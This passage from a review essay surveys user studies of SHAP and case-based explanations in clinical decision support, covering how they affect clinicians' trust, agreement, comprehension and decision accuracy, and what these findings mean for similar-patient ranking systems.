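The participants' comments are more informative than the percentages. People in the score group struggled lower in the list, where scores were nearly equal, and one wondered whether 1.05 or 1.08 was better. Several said they needed more than one explanation to make sense of the ranking. They also expressed more distrust of the ranking and the data. Scores at Great Ormond Street are just as close together, so clinicians there might have the same difficulty with attributions of scores.

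Chowdhury and colleagues also tested attributions of a ranking by asking 30 people to use them to put text passages in order. In a second task, the participants guessed the search query from the attributions, and a language model scored how close each guess came. These tasks test whether people can reconstruct an order or a query from attributions, but not whether they would notice that a ranking was wrong.

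Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, studied the other half of the problem. Their system predicted whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, using the most similar of 85 past cases. It compared five features with equal weights: gender, frame size, amount drunk, meal eaten and length of stay. Each of the 89 participants reviewed 12 predictions and saw four kinds of explanation three times each:

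- the most similar case alone
- that case with a table of similarities and differences
- that case with the same comparison in words
- the most similar case over the limit and the most similar case under it

Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it gave good information about the system's decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system in future. Neither the comparison in a table nor the one in words scored significantly better than the case alone. The table scored significantly better than the pair of opposing cases on all three questions, by about 0.4 points on the first. The paper's abstract mentions some benefit from supporting the similarity comparison, which is clear only against the opposing cases.

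The lower ratings for opposing cases do not make them a worse explanation. The researchers chose the 12 cases so that about half the predictions would be wrong, and they did not tell the participants. A display that lowers trust in such a system may be working as it should. Gates and colleagues found that ratings depended on whether a prediction was correct, but they did not establish the direction of the effect. They also did not ask participants to make their own predictions, so the study measured opinions rather than decisions.

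Most people can compare two evenings of drinking without help, but Gates and colleagues expect explanations of similarity to be more useful in complex fields. They cite two earlier medical studies. Lamy and colleagues showed 11 people a visual display of similarity between breast cancer cases, and they responded very positively. Doyle and colleagues found that cases close to the boundary between two decisions made better explanations for hospital admission in bronchiolitis, a lung infection, but not for alcohol limits. The most similar patient may therefore not always be the most useful one to show.

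### Trust and agreement among clinicians

Many more studies have shown clinicians SHAP values for predictions. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) examined 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support and found that researchers had typically tested them on small groups of clinicians. Two recent studies were also small. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP increased their trust in a program that classifies heartbeats. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave SHAP explanations average ratings between 3.60 and 4.60 on seven questions, but the paper warns against reading these ratings as evidence of clinical benefit. The ratings in both studies did not measure whether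 the clinicians' decisions had changed.

Interviews suggest that this trust comes partly from seeing familiar variables. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 study of cardiovascular professionals, many participants liked SHAP charts because the important variables matched their experience. One said they too would have expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, to matter most. But a model can rely on a sensible variable and still be wrong about the patient, so a familiar list of variables is weak evidence that a particular prediction is right.

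Trust can also fall for good reasons. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found that trust increased in 24 of 33 assessments. One study found a decrease because the explanations pointed to the wrong places in the images. A reader who loses some trust after seeing such a fault has learned something useful, so a higher trust score isn't always better.

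Agreement is easier to measure because researchers can compare a clinician's decision before and after the advice. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) did this with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They saw either the system's result alone, the result with SHAP values, or the result with SHAP values and a clinical explanation, with six written cases for each display. Acceptance was highest when the display included the clinical explanation.

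The size of the effect depended on the group. It was measured by weight of advice, which is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it completely. Among senior faculty, it averaged 0.34 for the result alone, 0.57 with SHAP values and 0.73 with the added clinical explanation. In surgical departments, the averages were 0.48, 0.50 and 0.58, and the differences were not statistically significant. Average usability scores for all the doctors rose from 60.3 out of 100 to 68.5 and 72.7. These gains in acceptance and ease of use would be harmful if the advice were wrong.

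*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, published in 2023, describes an earlier experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients each. Depending on the patient, they saw no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with simple feature importances. The AI suggestion strongly influenced their doses, but adding the explanation did not increase that influence. The doctors' ratings of the explanation's usefulness were also unrelated to whether it had affected their prescriptions, which is a reason to be cautious about studies that only collect ratings.

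*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a 2025 comparison of SHAP with two other methods, in which ten clinicians judged predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. In a thesis from the same project, Orlowska reports that infectious disease clinicians preferred SHAP, while emergency room clinicians preferred both SHAP and AraucanaXAI. The third method, a Bayesian network, took too much effort to follow and did not help them. These preferences do not show how often the clinicians agreed with the system or whether they were right to.

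### Whether readers understand the shares

In 2022, *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* concluded that clinicians did not understand SHAP values well enough without a spoken explanation. Four years later, a participant in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Several others found the axis labels and units unclear at first. Most called the chart intuitive after a short explanation, and some wanted it to show normal ranges too. But finding a chart intuitive does not show that someone knows what baseline the shares start from or how the program filled in absent values.

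Regular use doesn't show that people understand the explanations either. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their work schedules after an hour of training. Nurses who used the explanations more were more satisfied (r = 0.456), but satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look at them. The researchers did not check whether the nurses interpreted the charts correctly.

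*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, another method of scoring a model's inputs, on the cancer risk calculator QCancer. Among the participants, who were members of the public and medical students, the format of the explanation often affected comprehension and trust more than the method did. If a study compares a SHAP chart with a written explanation, any difference it finds may therefore be due to the format.

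### Whether decisions improve

The most detailed test of how Shapley values affect decisions comes from outside medicine. For *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, published in April 2026, researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets covering fraud, credit, income and the health of pregnant women. Participants judged whether each case was a risk after seeing a model's risk score, usually with a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short written reasons based on them.

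The researchers compared eight ways of filling in absent variables and a version with no explanation, all with the same screen layout. Each participant saw different versions without knowing which was which. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The first two columns compare each explanation with the no-explanation version, and the third compares it with the average rating of all the explanations.

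| Source of absent values | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal rule | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each variable drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional rule | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Altered record with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
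| Records with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version of the explanations reliably changed accuracy. Confidence rose most with the conditional rule, with altered records, and with averages as the reference. The conditional rule raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% but left the odds of a correct decision almost unchanged. The abstract says that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence", but the increase ranged from 2% to 58%.

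The standard errors for accuracy are mostly around 0.2, so the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement or loss. The model's errors had a much larger effect. The further its score was from the truth, the less likely participants were to decide correctly, while their confidence fell only slightly.

The researchers also checked whether automated tests of explanations predict people's opinions of them. One such test, masking, removes the most important variables and measures the effect on the model, much like the blurring test for image search. None of the automated measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated credit on a few variables were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use. An attribution that passes a masking test may therefore be of little help to a clinician.

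The audit reports no clinicians among its participants, and for four of the five datasets, at most about one in seven participants claimed to know the field. Clinicians might use explanations better because they can compare them with what they know about a patient. A study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 tested this possibility with other kinds of explanation. According to Digital Health Insights (2026), primary care physicians and laypeople in the study diagnosed skin lesions from images with different kinds of AI support, including a prediction alone and a prediction with text written by a language model.

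HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the physicians resisted incorrect advice better than the laypeople but performed best with the prediction alone. The written explanations raised confidence even when the model was wrong. People also relied on the AI more when they saw the explanation before forming their own view. None of the explanations was a Shapley attribution, but as in the audit, confidence grew without a matching gain in accuracy.

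The imaging review reports more favourable results. Of 34 studies that measured decisions, 23 found an improvement and four found no change in accuracy. Many of them, however, compared clinicians' performance before and after they received AI support. In one, diagnostic accuracy in neurosurgery rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI system that included explanations, but the prediction alone may have produced the whole gain. Measuring the effect of an explanation requires a group that sees the same prediction without the explanation. The review also cites a study in which explanations by example raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%, which is modest support for showing clinicians similar cases.

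### What carries over to a list of similar patients

The VeriStrat results transfer most directly because they follow from arithmetic rather than from how people read charts. If a similarity measure has redundant variables, Shapley values can divide credit equally among variables that would each have been enough alone. Any program that explains the measure must also choose whether to drop absent variables or fill them in. A hospital can check how much this choice matters by calculating both versions for a few of its own patients. Instability near a boundary also transfers if the payoff is a rank or a place in the top few, because a small change in a laboratory value can then move one case past another.

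Similar-patient systems are also likely to raise clinicians' confidence without improving their decisions, though this is less certain. These systems could display the same signed bars that participants in the audit saw. But those participants had a single risk score to accept or reject, while a clinician with a list of similar patients can open their records and look at their treatments and outcomes. Reading the records could expose a poor match that a bar chart would hide, but it could also make a poor match more persuasive, because a real patient with a known outcome is easier to believe than a number.

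The finding that people don't need help comparing cases probably does not transfer to a system like SupportPrim PT, which compares 29 variables, and is even less likely to transfer to embeddings, where a clinician can't see what the program compared. Clinicians also can't check attributions for a similarity ranking the way they check SHAP charts for a prediction. A cardiologist knows which blood markers usually indicate heart failure, but has no experience of how much urea should contribute to ranking one earlier patient above another.

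Researchers could use the kidney example to test clinicians' understanding because its answers are known. They could show clinicians the two cases with the shares obtained by subtraction, then ask which case matches the current patient better on creatinine (neither does) and whether a somewhat higher urea result for the current patient could reverse the order (it could). A control group should see the same list without the shares.

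To test how attributions affect clinicians' decisions, a study should include some lists of similar patients produced by a deliberately faulty similarity measure, such as one that counts kidney function three times. Clinicians who understand the attributions should follow those rankings less often.
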